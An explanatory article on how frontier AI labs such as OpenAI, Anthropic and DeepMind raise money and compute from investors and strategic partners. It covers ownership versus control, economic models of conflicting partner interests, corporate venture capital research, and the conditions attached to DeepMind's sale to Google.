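# How AI Labs Choose Investors and Strategic Partners, and What Happens When Interests Diverge

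## Why AI labs need outside partners, and what partners receive

A frontier lab is a company that develops some of the most capable AI models. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral compete with them. A lab trains a model by running it over huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Once the model is on sale, the lab needs more chips to answer customers' requests. The industry uses the word "compute" for the chips, data centres and cloud services that both jobs require.

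Google DeepMind can draw on the profits of its parent, Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, and their sales have not covered the compute they want, so they take money and computing power from outsiders. OpenAI first relied on donations, but these fell short. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion of pledges and had received $133 million by 2021. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind's total expenses were $442 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer investors a return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

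### How much the labs need

The sums are now more than a hundred times larger. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip designer Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to an unnamed source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

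Against that, The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue in late November at about $50 billion a year. Much of that money goes to suppliers. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, from Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That is equivalent to most of the roughly $12.5 billion OpenAI takes in each quarter at a rate of $50 billion a year.

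Anthropic's figures are easier to check, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts first. It received about $91.6 billion from that sale, before fees, and a further $26 billion from seven chip and cloud companies that bought shares privately at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Six months earlier it had raised $65 billion from private investors.

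Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than any of this. It has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which took the figure from an amended share-sale filing. About half falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the next year's obligations slightly exceed that, even before salaries. Revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, and the obligations will be much smaller relative to revenue if it keeps growing, but Anthropic took them on before it had the money coming in.

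Labs need partners mainly because they must arrange computing capacity years before they know what it will earn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the risk at a conference in December 2025, in remarks that EconoTimes summarised. If a lab orders too little, customers leave for competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Even a lab this cautious needs someone else to cover the cost until the revenue arrives.

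### Who the backers are

A financial investor seeks only a return on its shares. Coatue Management, an American investment firm, is one example. It co-led Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

A strategic investor is a company that invests partly to help its own business. Amazon, for example, sells cloud services and designs chips, and its $50 billion investment in OpenAI came with a commercial partnership. A sovereign investor is a fund that a government owns or directs, such as Singapore's GIC, which led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in early 2026.

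Anthropic gained public shareholders, the people and funds who buy shares on a stock exchange, when its stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering consisted of 1.127 billion shares, roughly 8% of the company, at $83 each.

A few backers don't fit these categories well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first institutional round in 2021 as an individual. Salesforce, a software company, invests through a venture arm that also holds shares in Cohere, another AI developer. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an arm invests for returns or to get something useful to its parent. The categories describe motives, which have to be inferred from what else a backer owns and sells.

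### What a backer can receive

The simplest thing a partner can receive is shares, which give it part of any rise in the lab's value. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and its stake was worth about $161 billion at the IPO offer price, according to a calculation from the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Its holder has a claim ahead of shareholders if the lab fails, and can convert the note into a larger stake if the lab does well. Amazon holds both shares and convertible notes in Anthropic. Converting all the notes would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%, but a cap in the contract currently prevents full conversion.

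Other notes only finance a purchase. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash as rent for the equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) takes the terms from contracts that Anthropic had to publish. Under normal conditions the notes carry 9% interest, and each quarter Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it. At that rate an unpaid debt doubles in just under eight years. The notes make Broadcom a creditor as well as a supplier, which gives it leverage over Anthropic.

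Some backers use milestone funding, releasing their money in parts as the lab meets stated targets. This lets the backer withhold the rest if the lab falls behind, and gives the lab a reason to pursue whatever the targets measure. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, of which $15 billion came up front and $35 billion depends on conditions (Siegler, 2026, *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*). Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract.

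A partner with a share of revenue earns money on every sale, whether or not the lab makes a profit. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft kept Microsoft's 20% revenue share. Cloud companies similarly keep a fee when they resell a lab's models. In 2023 Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. Lichtenberg reported that the figure was about 44% for January to September 2026.

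In a compute commitment, a lab promises to buy a stated amount of compute from a supplier. The supplier gets years of guaranteed sales, and the lab bears the risk that demand falls short. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, both "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed another $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together, these three investors account for a little under a third of Anthropic's total obligations.

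A licence to a lab's models lets a partner build and sell products on them without first matching the lab's research. Microsoft used OpenAI's models this way in its Copilot assistant, which it then built into Windows. A lab may also grant exclusivity, a promise to use only one partner for some purpose. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years. Exclusivity strengthens the partner in every later negotiation because the lab can't turn to a competitor.

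The remaining rights concern decisions and knowledge. A vote lets a shareholder help elect directors and approve major steps such as a merger. A board seat gives its holder a say in the board's decisions, including who should be chief executive. Spark Capital, a venture firm, gained board representation at Anthropic when it led a $450 million round in 2023. A board observer attends meetings and sees the papers but has no vote. The position gives the observer early knowledge and the chance to act on it elsewhere. A veto lets its holder block a particular decision, such as a sale of the company, but not force any other.

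A partner can obtain a lab's confidential information without any role on its board, and that information helps the partner bargain with the lab or compete against it. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its marketplace arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". All three companies sell their own AI models or assistants.

### Owning a lab and controlling it

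Ownership is a claim on a company's value, while control is the power to decide who runs it and what it does. In most small firms the same people have both, but the large AI labs have deliberately separated them.

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but have no votes, because their shares are non-voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), this class of shares belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". The seven co-founders and an independent trust hold the deciding votes through special shares that carry no claim on the company's value. Public shareholders get one vote per share, but the founders' company alone has 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

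OpenAI achieved a similar result in a different way. Microsoft is its largest outside owner, with about 23%. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that the company grew out of, owns slightly less but appoints every director and can remove any of them.

An owner without votes can still have power. A cloud company that supplies much of a lab's compute can affect when the lab trains its next model, even without a board seat. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that dependence on a scarce input gives power to whoever provides it, including the power to set prices and terms of access. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract relationships from over 13,000 public documents, and mapped which of about 9,700 organisations supply others with chips, capital, models and data. The map can show where a supplier could apply pressure, but not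 whether any supplier has done so, and Cen and colleagues point out that public documents leave out private deals.

So three questions are worth asking about any backer: how much of the lab it owns, what it can vote on, and what the lab would lose if it left. An ownership percentage covers only the first, and it goes out of date quickly because existing holders own a smaller fraction of the lab each time it issues new shares. Microsoft had 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. The next funding round valued the company at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it, so a 27% stake would have shrunk to about 23%. The $11 billion raised in November, at a $1.25 trillion valuation, would have reduced each earlier holder's stake by less than a hundredth of its size.

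The OpenAI figures below are Siegler's estimates from March 2026, and they assume that every promised payment arrives. SoftBank's figure comes from its own disclosures, but Nvidia's is closer to a guess. The Anthropic figures come from its final prospectus. The banks that managed the share sale later bought 147 million extra shares, which lowers Amazon's and Google's stakes by less than 0.2 percentage points.

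xAI no longer has outside holders of its own. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. An investor who wants a part of xAI now has to buy the rockets too. At Mistral, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, announced a stake of about 11% when it led a funding round in September 2025.

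| Lab | Main outside holders | Date of figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft 23%, SoftBank 13%, Amazon 6%, Nvidia 4% | March 2026 | Estimates by Siegler |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, all non-voting | 19 November 2026 | Final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg |
| xAI | SpaceX, 100% | February 2026 | SpaceX's purchase of the company |
| Mistral | ASML, about 11% | September 2025 | ASML's announcement |

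## When a partner gains from a lab's success and when it does not

Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic's shares rise. It also sells compute to Anthropic and sells its own AI models to some of Anthropic's customers. Whether Amazon benefits overall when Anthropic does well depends on the relative size of these interests and on what "doing well" means.

### Three meanings of success

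The most obvious measure of a lab's success is the price investors put on the whole company. Another is technical leadership, meaning models that can do more than anyone else's or do it more cheaply. Labs also have stated missions. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies legally required to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

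A lab's value, leadership and mission often advance together. A better model brings in customers, raises the share price and gives the lab more money for safety research. But a partner can want one of the three and be indifferent or hostile to another.

A chip maker gets paid whether or not a training run was a good idea. It gains from a race for technical leadership even if the lab never earns back what it spends on the race. A software company with a licence to the lab's models wants those models to be as good as possible, but would also like the lab to stay out of the software business. A venture fund that plans to sell its shares in the lab within a year cares about the price when it sells. It has little reason to defend research that will matter in five years, unless the buyers care about that research.

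Partners' interests are hardest to predict when a lab acts on its mission. Suppose a lab delays a new model by three months for safety tests. Its financial investors probably lose money and its cloud supplier loses some sales, but a backer with a competing model gains three months to catch up. The investor who objects least to the delay may therefore be the one who would mind least if the lab failed.

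A partner's interests align with the lab's if the partner is better off overall whenever the lab succeeds, taking into account all the partner's other holdings and businesses. This condition is demanding, and it is easiest to check for market value, which is already measured in dollars.

### What an extra dollar of lab value is worth to a partner

Suppose that something raises a lab's value by one dollar. A partner that owns shares in the lab, sells it compute and has competing products gains:

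a + m·s − k

Here a is the partner's share of the lab, s is the extra compute the lab buys from the partner, m is the partner's profit margin on that compute, and k is the profit the partner's own competing products lose. A company's value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so s and k must also cover many years, in today's money.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a partner owns 14% of a lab, and each extra dollar of lab value comes with 20 cents of extra compute purchases from the partner, which earns a 30% margin on them. The partner then gains 14 cents from its stake and 6 cents from compute, or 20 cents before counting competition. If competition from the lab cuts profit on the partner's own products by 10 cents, the partner still gains 10 cents. If it cuts profit by 25 cents, the partner loses 5 cents overall, even though it is both an owner and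 a supplier.

In that last case the partner also gains 5 cents for every dollar of value the lab loses. It would welcome the safety delay described above, but it would be just as happy if a product failed or the lab's best researchers left.

The sign of s can also change. A lab that wins new customers usually needs more compute, but a lab can also become more valuable by serving the same customers with fewer chips. If it saves a dollar on its compute bill, its value rises by a dollar and the supplier's sales fall by a dollar, so s is −1. With the same stake and margin, the supplier gains 14 cents on its shares and loses 30 cents of profit, a net loss of 16 cents. This assumes the lab doesn't use the spare chips to serve more people, though in practice it often would. A compute commitment also delays the effect, since the lab has to keep paying until the commitment ends.

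| Illustrative case | a | s | m | k | Partner's gain per extra dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial investor with no other interests | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +$0.14 |
| Supplier with weak competing products | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Supplier with strong competing products | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | −$0.05 |
| Supplier without competing products, when the lab saves a dollar on compute | 0.14 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | −$0.16 |

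So a partner may gain from one kind of success and lose from another. If OpenAI earns its extra dollar by selling to drug companies, Microsoft's office software business loses little or nothing, but k could be large if the dollar comes from a product that replaces Word and Excel. Outsiders can often look up a partner's share of a lab and make a fair guess at the partner's profit on compute. The value of k often decides whether the total is positive, but outsiders can't look it up because it depends on what the lab's customers would otherwise have bought.

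Well before the AI boom, *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) modelled a similar problem, in which a founder can raise money from an independent venture capitalist or from a company with its own business to protect. In Fulghieri and Sevilir's (2009) summary, the company offers synergies but exposes the start-up to a conflict of interest. In the model, the right choice depends on how the start-up's product affects the investor's. If the two are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable, the founder should take the company's money. If the start-up is a mild substitute, which would take some of the investor's customers, the founder does better with the venture capitalist. If it is a strong substitute, the founder should use a syndicate, a group of investors who share the deal.

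The payoff formula suggests one reason why the company returns as an investor when the conflict is worst. A company that stands to lose a lot from the start-up will fight it whether or not it invests, and giving it some shares raises a, which makes fighting less attractive. Other investors in the syndicate can meanwhile supervise the start-up.

The harder problem in applying Hellmann to AI is that a cloud company is usually both a complement and a substitute to an AI lab. Google sells chips to Anthropic, but its Gemini models compete with Claude. Hellmann's categories are still useful, but one has to apply them to each line of the partner's business and then add up the results.

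### Shares in a rival lab

An investor that also owns part of a rival lab has something more to subtract. Let b be its share of the rival, and d the part of the lab's extra dollar that comes out of the rival's value. Counting shares alone, the investor gains:

a − b·d

Suppose an investor holds equal shares in two labs, and one lab loses d dollars of value for each dollar the other gains. The investor gains if d is below 1, breaks even if d is exactly 1, and loses if d is above 1. Price cuts to win each other's customers can push d above 1, because the losing lab may lose more than the winner gains, with customers keeping the difference. Such an investor would prefer that the labs not compete this way, though economists dispute how much shared ownership changes what companies do.

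An investor with unequal stakes in two labs can have interests that align with one lab's but not the other's. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and, by the March 2026 estimate given earlier, about 6% of OpenAI. If Anthropic gained a dollar entirely at OpenAI's expense, Amazon's shares would gain about 8.6 cents overall. But if OpenAI gained a dollar, Amazon's shares would lose value overall if more than about 41 cents of that gain came at Anthropic's expense. On this count, Amazon is a safer ally for Anthropic than for OpenAI, even though it has promised OpenAI far more cash.

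A cloud company that supplies both labs may sell about the same amount of compute whichever lab wins a customer, so its compute sales give it little reason to favor either. It would care more if the customer moved to a lab that used another cloud.

### Why a stake does not cure hold-up

Besides being affected by outside changes in the lab's fortunes, a partner such as a supplier can use the lab's dependence on it to demand better terms after the deal is made. This is called hold-up.

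A careful contract can only partly protect a lab from this. As Grossman and Hart (1986) explained in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, nobody can write down in advance what should happen in every possible situation, so somebody has to decide the matters that the contract leaves out. They define ownership as the right to make those decisions. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether it happens and can charge for agreeing.

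In their model the second run does go ahead, because both sides can gain from it and can agree on a price once the facts are clear. Ownership affects how they split the gain, which affects how much each side is willing to invest beforehand. A publisher who expects the printer to take much of the profit from a best-seller has less reason to spend money making the book into one.

A lab that has spent a year adapting its software to one company's chips is in much the same position as the publisher. If it needs more capacity than it ordered, the owner of the data centre decides whether to provide it and at what price. The supplier also takes a risk, because a data centre designed for one lab is worth less if that lab leaves. This is partly why suppliers ask for compute commitments. Both sides can respond by investing less in each other or by paying to keep alternatives open. For example, a lab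 may spend engineering time making its models run on several kinds of chip, which it wouldn't need to do if it could trust its supplier.

A supplier that owns part of a lab can still gain by charging it more. Suppose a supplier with a 14% stake finds a way to charge the lab $1 billion more for the same compute. If the lab's value falls by the same amount, the supplier's shares lose about $140 million, so it comes out about $860 million ahead. The other shareholders bear the rest of the loss. For any stake a, the supplier keeps 1 − a of each extra dollar it charges. A 14% stake therefore reduces its gain from the price increase by 14%, which is far too little to prevent the increase.

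That calculation assumes that the lab keeps buying as much as before and that its value drops one for one. Neither assumption is safe. A price increase might force the lab to delay a model or turn customers away, so that its value falls by several dollars for each dollar it pays. But the supplier's loss on its shares would exceed its gain only if the lab's value fell by more than about $7 for each dollar. (One divided by 0.14 is 7.1.)

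The other assumption matters more, because at a 30% margin the supplier would lose its whole $860 million advantage if the lab moved about $2.9 billion of purchases elsewhere. The lab's best protection is therefore another supplier, and its current one will treat the lab better if it believes the lab can leave. Reputation may also protect the lab. Grossman and Hart model a relationship that ends after two periods, but a cloud company that takes advantage of one lab still has to persuade the next one to sign.

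If the supplier owned the entire lab, as Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, a would be 1 and the supplier would gain nothing by overcharging. But Grossman and Hart also show a drawback of full ownership. An owner who can decide everything can't convincingly promise to intervene only when it would help, because no contract spells out its rights. The managers of the company it bought then have less reason to invest in ideas that the owner may override. A lab that sells itself to its supplier therefore removes one source of conflict but can no longer refuse the supplier's decisions.

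### Who decides when interests conflict

The payoff formula has no term for a lab's mission, because a partner can't sell it or collect dividends on it. A model that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1992 has room for something close to it. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives a version with numbers. (This is the same Oliver Hart who wrote with Grossman.)

A founder with an idea but no money raises funds from an investor. Their project produces cash, which they share, and "private benefits", such as satisfaction in the work or a better reputation, which only the founder enjoys. The founder receives 10% of the cash. Continuing the project would give him $100 in private benefits, while closing it would save $200 in cash. Closing would leave the two of them $100 better off in total, but a founder who has control will carry on, because he would receive only $20 of the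 saving and lose his $100 in private benefits.

If closing the project would save only $80, it should continue, because the founder's private benefit of $100 is larger than the saving. An investor with control would close it anyway, because she gets none of that benefit.

They could try to bargain. In the first case the investor can pay the founder to close the project, and any sum between $80 and $180 leaves both better off. In the second case the founder would have to pay the investor between $72 and $92 to keep it open, and he doesn't have the money, which is why he needed an investor. Likewise, a rich partner can buy concessions from an AI lab that holds control, but a lab short of cash can't easily buy them back.

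A lab's mission resembles a private benefit in this model. If a safety research programme costs $80 million, earns nothing, and is worth $100 million to the founders, a purely financial investor with control would cancel it. Any protection the research gives the public is extra value that the model leaves out, which strengthens the case for leaving the founders in charge. But founders who keep control can also use it for themselves. Hart's examples of private benefits include giving jobs to incompetent friends.

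Aghion and Bolton concluded that the investor should have control when pursuing cash alone does little damage, and the founder should have it otherwise, with the line drawn so that the investor can expect to recover her money. Venture capital contracts are broadly similar, judging by a study Hart describes, in which Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies. The contracts often gave the investors more control if a measure such as earnings fell below a set level. The venture capitalists took full control when a company did badly, and gave up most of their control but kept their claim on its cash when it did very well.

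Amazon's and Google's large, non-voting stakes in Anthropic seem suited to a company that is doing very well, but these partners have other sources of power in bad times. Hart points out that shareholders make a company's decisions while it can pay its debts, and creditors gain rights over it when it can't. Amazon and Broadcom hold notes, so both could have more say in a crisis at Anthropic than their lack of votes suggests.

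A strategic investor also differs from the investor in this model, who wants only the project's cash. Hart mentions that a founder who controls a project may be tempted to drain money from it by having it trade on bad terms with another company the founder owns. A cloud company that gained control of a lab it invested in could face the same temptation, because it already owns a business that can trade with the lab. That weakens the argument for a clause giving a strategic investor control when a lab gets into trouble, even where the same clause would be reasonable for a venture fund.

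Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, examined the same danger between competitors as a question of antitrust law. They separated an investor's financial interest in another company from its control over that company. An investor that owns 14% of a competing lab but doesn't control it loses 14 cents for every dollar of profit it takes from the lab, so it has slightly less reason to compete hard. If the same investor controls the lab, it can make the lab give up that dollar, perhaps by raising the lab's prices so that customers switch to the investor, for a net gain of 86 cents.

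A full owner would have no reason to do that, because it would be taking the dollar from itself. Partial ownership with control can therefore harm competition more than a full merger. In the extreme case, the investor would take the lab's product off the market to protect its own.

An investor's influence also matters between suppliers and customers. Hunold and Schluetter model it as making the target company adopt the investor's objectives, as though the target owned part of the investor. A lab under its cloud supplier's influence would treat the supplier's lost sales as partly its own loss, and so hesitate to move its work to a cheaper cloud. Non-voting shares reduce this risk, but they do nothing about the price of compute the lab has already promised to buy, or about extra capacity that only the supplier can provide.

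### What happened when start-ups took money from large companies

Since the 1960s, American corporations have run funds that invest in start-ups. Economists call this corporate venture capital and have decades of data on it, from industries where the sums were much smaller than in AI.

Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, in *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), studied when founders accept money from corporations. They followed a random sample of 701 American technology ventures through 4,077 funding rounds up to 2003. The ventures had first raised money between 1979 and 1995 and worked in medicine, biotechnology, communications, electronics and software. A corporation invested in about one round in five, and 55% of the ventures had a corporate investor at some point. Independent venture capitalists took part in 84% of the rounds that included a corporation, so few founders relied on a corporation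 alone.

The best predictor of corporate investment was the need for money. When a funding round was one standard deviation larger, the probability of a corporate investor rose by 10%. That probability rose by 4% with a similar increase in the industry's need for factories and equipment. A greater need for marketing had no clear effect.

Katila and colleagues also tested whether founders wait to take a corporate investor until they can protect themselves. The probability of a corporate investor rose by 4% in later rounds, when a venture's technology and plans were harder to copy or redirect, and by 2% in industries where companies could protect inventions by keeping them secret. The effect of a later round was stronger when the venture needed a lot of money. Katila and colleagues were surprised that strong patents made no measurable difference. They suggest that a patent reveals information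 to competitors, and that corporations may avoid start-ups whose technology they can't use.

These patterns come from completed deals, so Katila and colleagues couldn't see the offers that founders turned down. They also measured secrecy and the need for factories by industry, not for each venture. Corporations themselves may also prefer later rounds, because by then it is easier to tell which start-ups are good. But the interviews make the defensive explanation more believable. A former head of the venture arm at Sun, a computer maker, told them that "the interests of a corporation and a venture are seldom, if ever, aligned". Some corporate investors said they avoided board seats because a director owes duties to the start-up, and they wanted to stay free to pursue their employer's interests. One founder said she made a large deal for a well-known corporation to resell her company's product,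 but gave it no board seat and didn't let it invest.

*Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* (Dushnitsky and Shaver, 2009) examined investors that might compete with the start-up, using data on 1,646 start-ups that received funding in the 1990s. In industries with weak legal protection for inventions, a corporation was less likely to invest if the start-up's invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry, but where protection was strong, it was more likely to. The paper's explanation is that a corporation won't invest until it has seen the invention, and a founder won't show it to someone who could copy it.

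This result may be consistent with Katila and colleagues' finding about patents, despite the apparent contradiction, because they looked for an average effect across all corporate investors. Many of those investors were probably not competitors, and a start-up has less to fear from showing its designs to a company that can't use them. Protection would matter mostly where the investor is also a potential rival. Dushnitsky and Shaver isolated that case, which is the one that most resembles Google and Anthropic.

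The payoff formula leaves out the risk of copying. An investor can gain by learning from a lab even if the lab's value doesn't change that year. The lab is harmed later, when the investor sells a better competing product.

Founders' fears could still be exaggerated. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compared the patents of venture-backed companies with and without corporate investors. Its main sample was 2,129 companies that went public between 1980 and 2004, of which 462 had at least one corporate investor. In the three years before going public, those 462 companies produced 26.9% more patents than the others, and each patent received 17.6% more citations from later patents. In the year they went public and the three years after, they produced 44.9% more patents, with 13.2% more citations each.

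Corporations might have picked more inventive companies. To test this, Chemmanur and colleagues matched companies that looked alike when they went public, and found gaps of about 25% before the share sale and 45% after. They also examined start-ups that never went public. Those first funded by a corporation had about as many patents at that point as those first funded by an independent fund, but they produced more over the next five years. This makes it more likely that the corporate investors helped, though Chemmanur and colleagues say they can't rule out that corporations were better at spotting start-ups about to become more inventive.

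They found evidence for two ways corporations might help. Start-ups were more inventive when their technology was close to the business of the investor's parent company, perhaps because the parent could give better advice. Corporate investors also waited longer before abandoning a struggling company. An independent fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years, but a corporation doesn't. Pay may matter too. A survey in 2000 found that 68% of corporate funds didn't offer managers the share of investment profits that is standard at independent funds. The managers' bonuses depended on the parent company's results instead. That makes it easier for managers to be patient with failure, but also gives them a reason to put the parent first.

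Chemmanur and colleagues contrast their findings with Hellmann's argument that corporations may invest mainly to benefit themselves. The two conflict less than they appear to, because if founders follow Hellmann's advice, those whose products complement a corporation's will take its money and those who would compete with it will mostly stay away. A study of completed deals would then find mainly good matches. Consistent with this, Ivanov and Xie (2010), in *Do Corporate Venture Capitalists Add Value to Start-Up Firms?*, found that corporate investors added value only when the start-up had a strategic fit with the parent company.

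Patents also measure technical success, and a start-up can become more inventive without its founders or other shareholders getting richer. Kim and Park (2017), in *Two Faces of Early Corporate Venture Capital Funding*, found that early corporate funding promoted innovation but made it harder for start-ups to go public. Earlier studies that Chemmanur and colleagues cite found the opposite about going public, so the effect on founders' and investors' returns remains unsettled, while the benefit to technical output has better support.

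### How far this applies to AI labs

The average funding round in Katila and colleagues' sample was about $4 million, which a single venture fund could provide. If the need for money pushes founders towards corporate investors even at that scale, it should push AI labs much harder. Siegler made this argument in *Conflicts & Interests in AI*, when Amazon was still in talks to invest in OpenAI. Investors used to try to avoid conflicts of interest, or at least to appear to. In his view, the labs' need for as much money as possible has worn that norm away.

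At least for Anthropic, though, dependence on partners now shows more in compute than in cash. Its fundraising in 2026 showed that it can get money from investors who don't sell AI models, but those investors can't supply data centres. Anthropic is therefore more like the start-up that needed a factory than the one that needed money, and only a few companies can supply the compute.

AI labs also lack some of the defences that the start-ups used. OpenAI could not wait until its products were mature, and first took Microsoft's money three years before it released ChatGPT. Secrecy is difficult when a lab runs its models on an investor's machines and sells them through that investor's marketplace. Dushnitsky and Shaver's evidence implies that weak protection should have kept labs away from investors in their own industry. Labs took the money anyway, which suggests that they had few alternatives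 or thought their lead would be hard to copy, even for someone who could see part of it.

Labs have the advantage of several corporate investors, which most of those start-ups lacked. Only a quarter of the corporate rounds in Katila and colleagues' sample included more than one corporation. Anthropic has Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors and buys compute from all of them, so it can threaten to move some of its work if one raises its prices. But it can credibly threaten to move only as much work as the other two have spare capacity to take on.

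## How labs have decided whose money to take

Emails and contracts written before a deal was signed are better evidence of why a lab chose one backer over another than founders' later accounts, which tend to change once they know how the deal turned out. Announcements made at the time of the deal also help, although companies write them partly to please their new partners. The best-documented choices are DeepMind's in 2014 and OpenAI's between 2016 and 2019. For Anthropic and Mistral, the evidence is mostly public statements.

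### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence. He seems to have looked for an investor who believed it was possible. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, he spent a year seeking an invitation to speak at a conference so that he could get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Hodson attributes the choice of Thiel to their shared belief that artificial general intelligence was possible, but Hassabis has never said why he wanted Thiel in particular.

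Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Price clearly didn't decide the sale, because Facebook had offered more, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Elon Musk, an early investor, also tried to buy the company and failed.

DeepMind could also have stayed independent. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. These accounts are compatible, since a founder with plenty of cash may still not want to spend the next ten years raising more. The games plan also looks weak in hindsight, because Hassabis had already closed one games studio, in 2005, and by 2017 DeepMind was losing £282 million a year.

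Reports from 2014 confirm that DeepMind's founders asked for conditions when they sold the company to Google. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on the day the sale became public that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. In October, the BBC programme *Newsnight* showed a DeepMind video that also mentioned a promise not to give the company's software to the US military. One of the guests recorded this in a transcript, *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*. A profile from later that year, which 9to5Google quoted, described Hassabis as still setting up the board.

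Hodson later learned of a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. One person familiar with the deal told him that it put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the ethics board's control. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. If these accounts are accurate, the founders had obtained strong rights over a future invention and much weaker ones over anything DeepMind made in the meantime.

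### What became of DeepMind's conditions

Outsiders never learned whether the ethics board did anything. The Guardian asked about it repeatedly and got one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened, that it was "progressing very well" and that it was internal. DeepMind wouldn't say who was on the board or what they discussed.

Google's first large intervention concerned a product the agreement apparently didn't cover. Suleyman ran a health division that used hospital records, and in 2016 he had promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. Google absorbed the division in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind replied to Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

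The founders also spent years negotiating for more independence, but the talks failed in 2021. The Verge, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that a different ethics board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. Google, as the sole shareholder, decided whatever the 2014 contract had left open, as Grossman and Hart's argument about ownership would predict. Hodson identified two other sources of influence for Hassabis, the loyalty of his researchers and the good publicity they brought Google, but these helped him only while Google feared losing them.

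The promise about military use lasted longer. In February 2025 Google removed a ban on military uses from its AI principles. "Our values and our intent has not changed," Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). Two months later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked whether he had compromised on the 2014 condition in exchange for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that capable models were now freely available.

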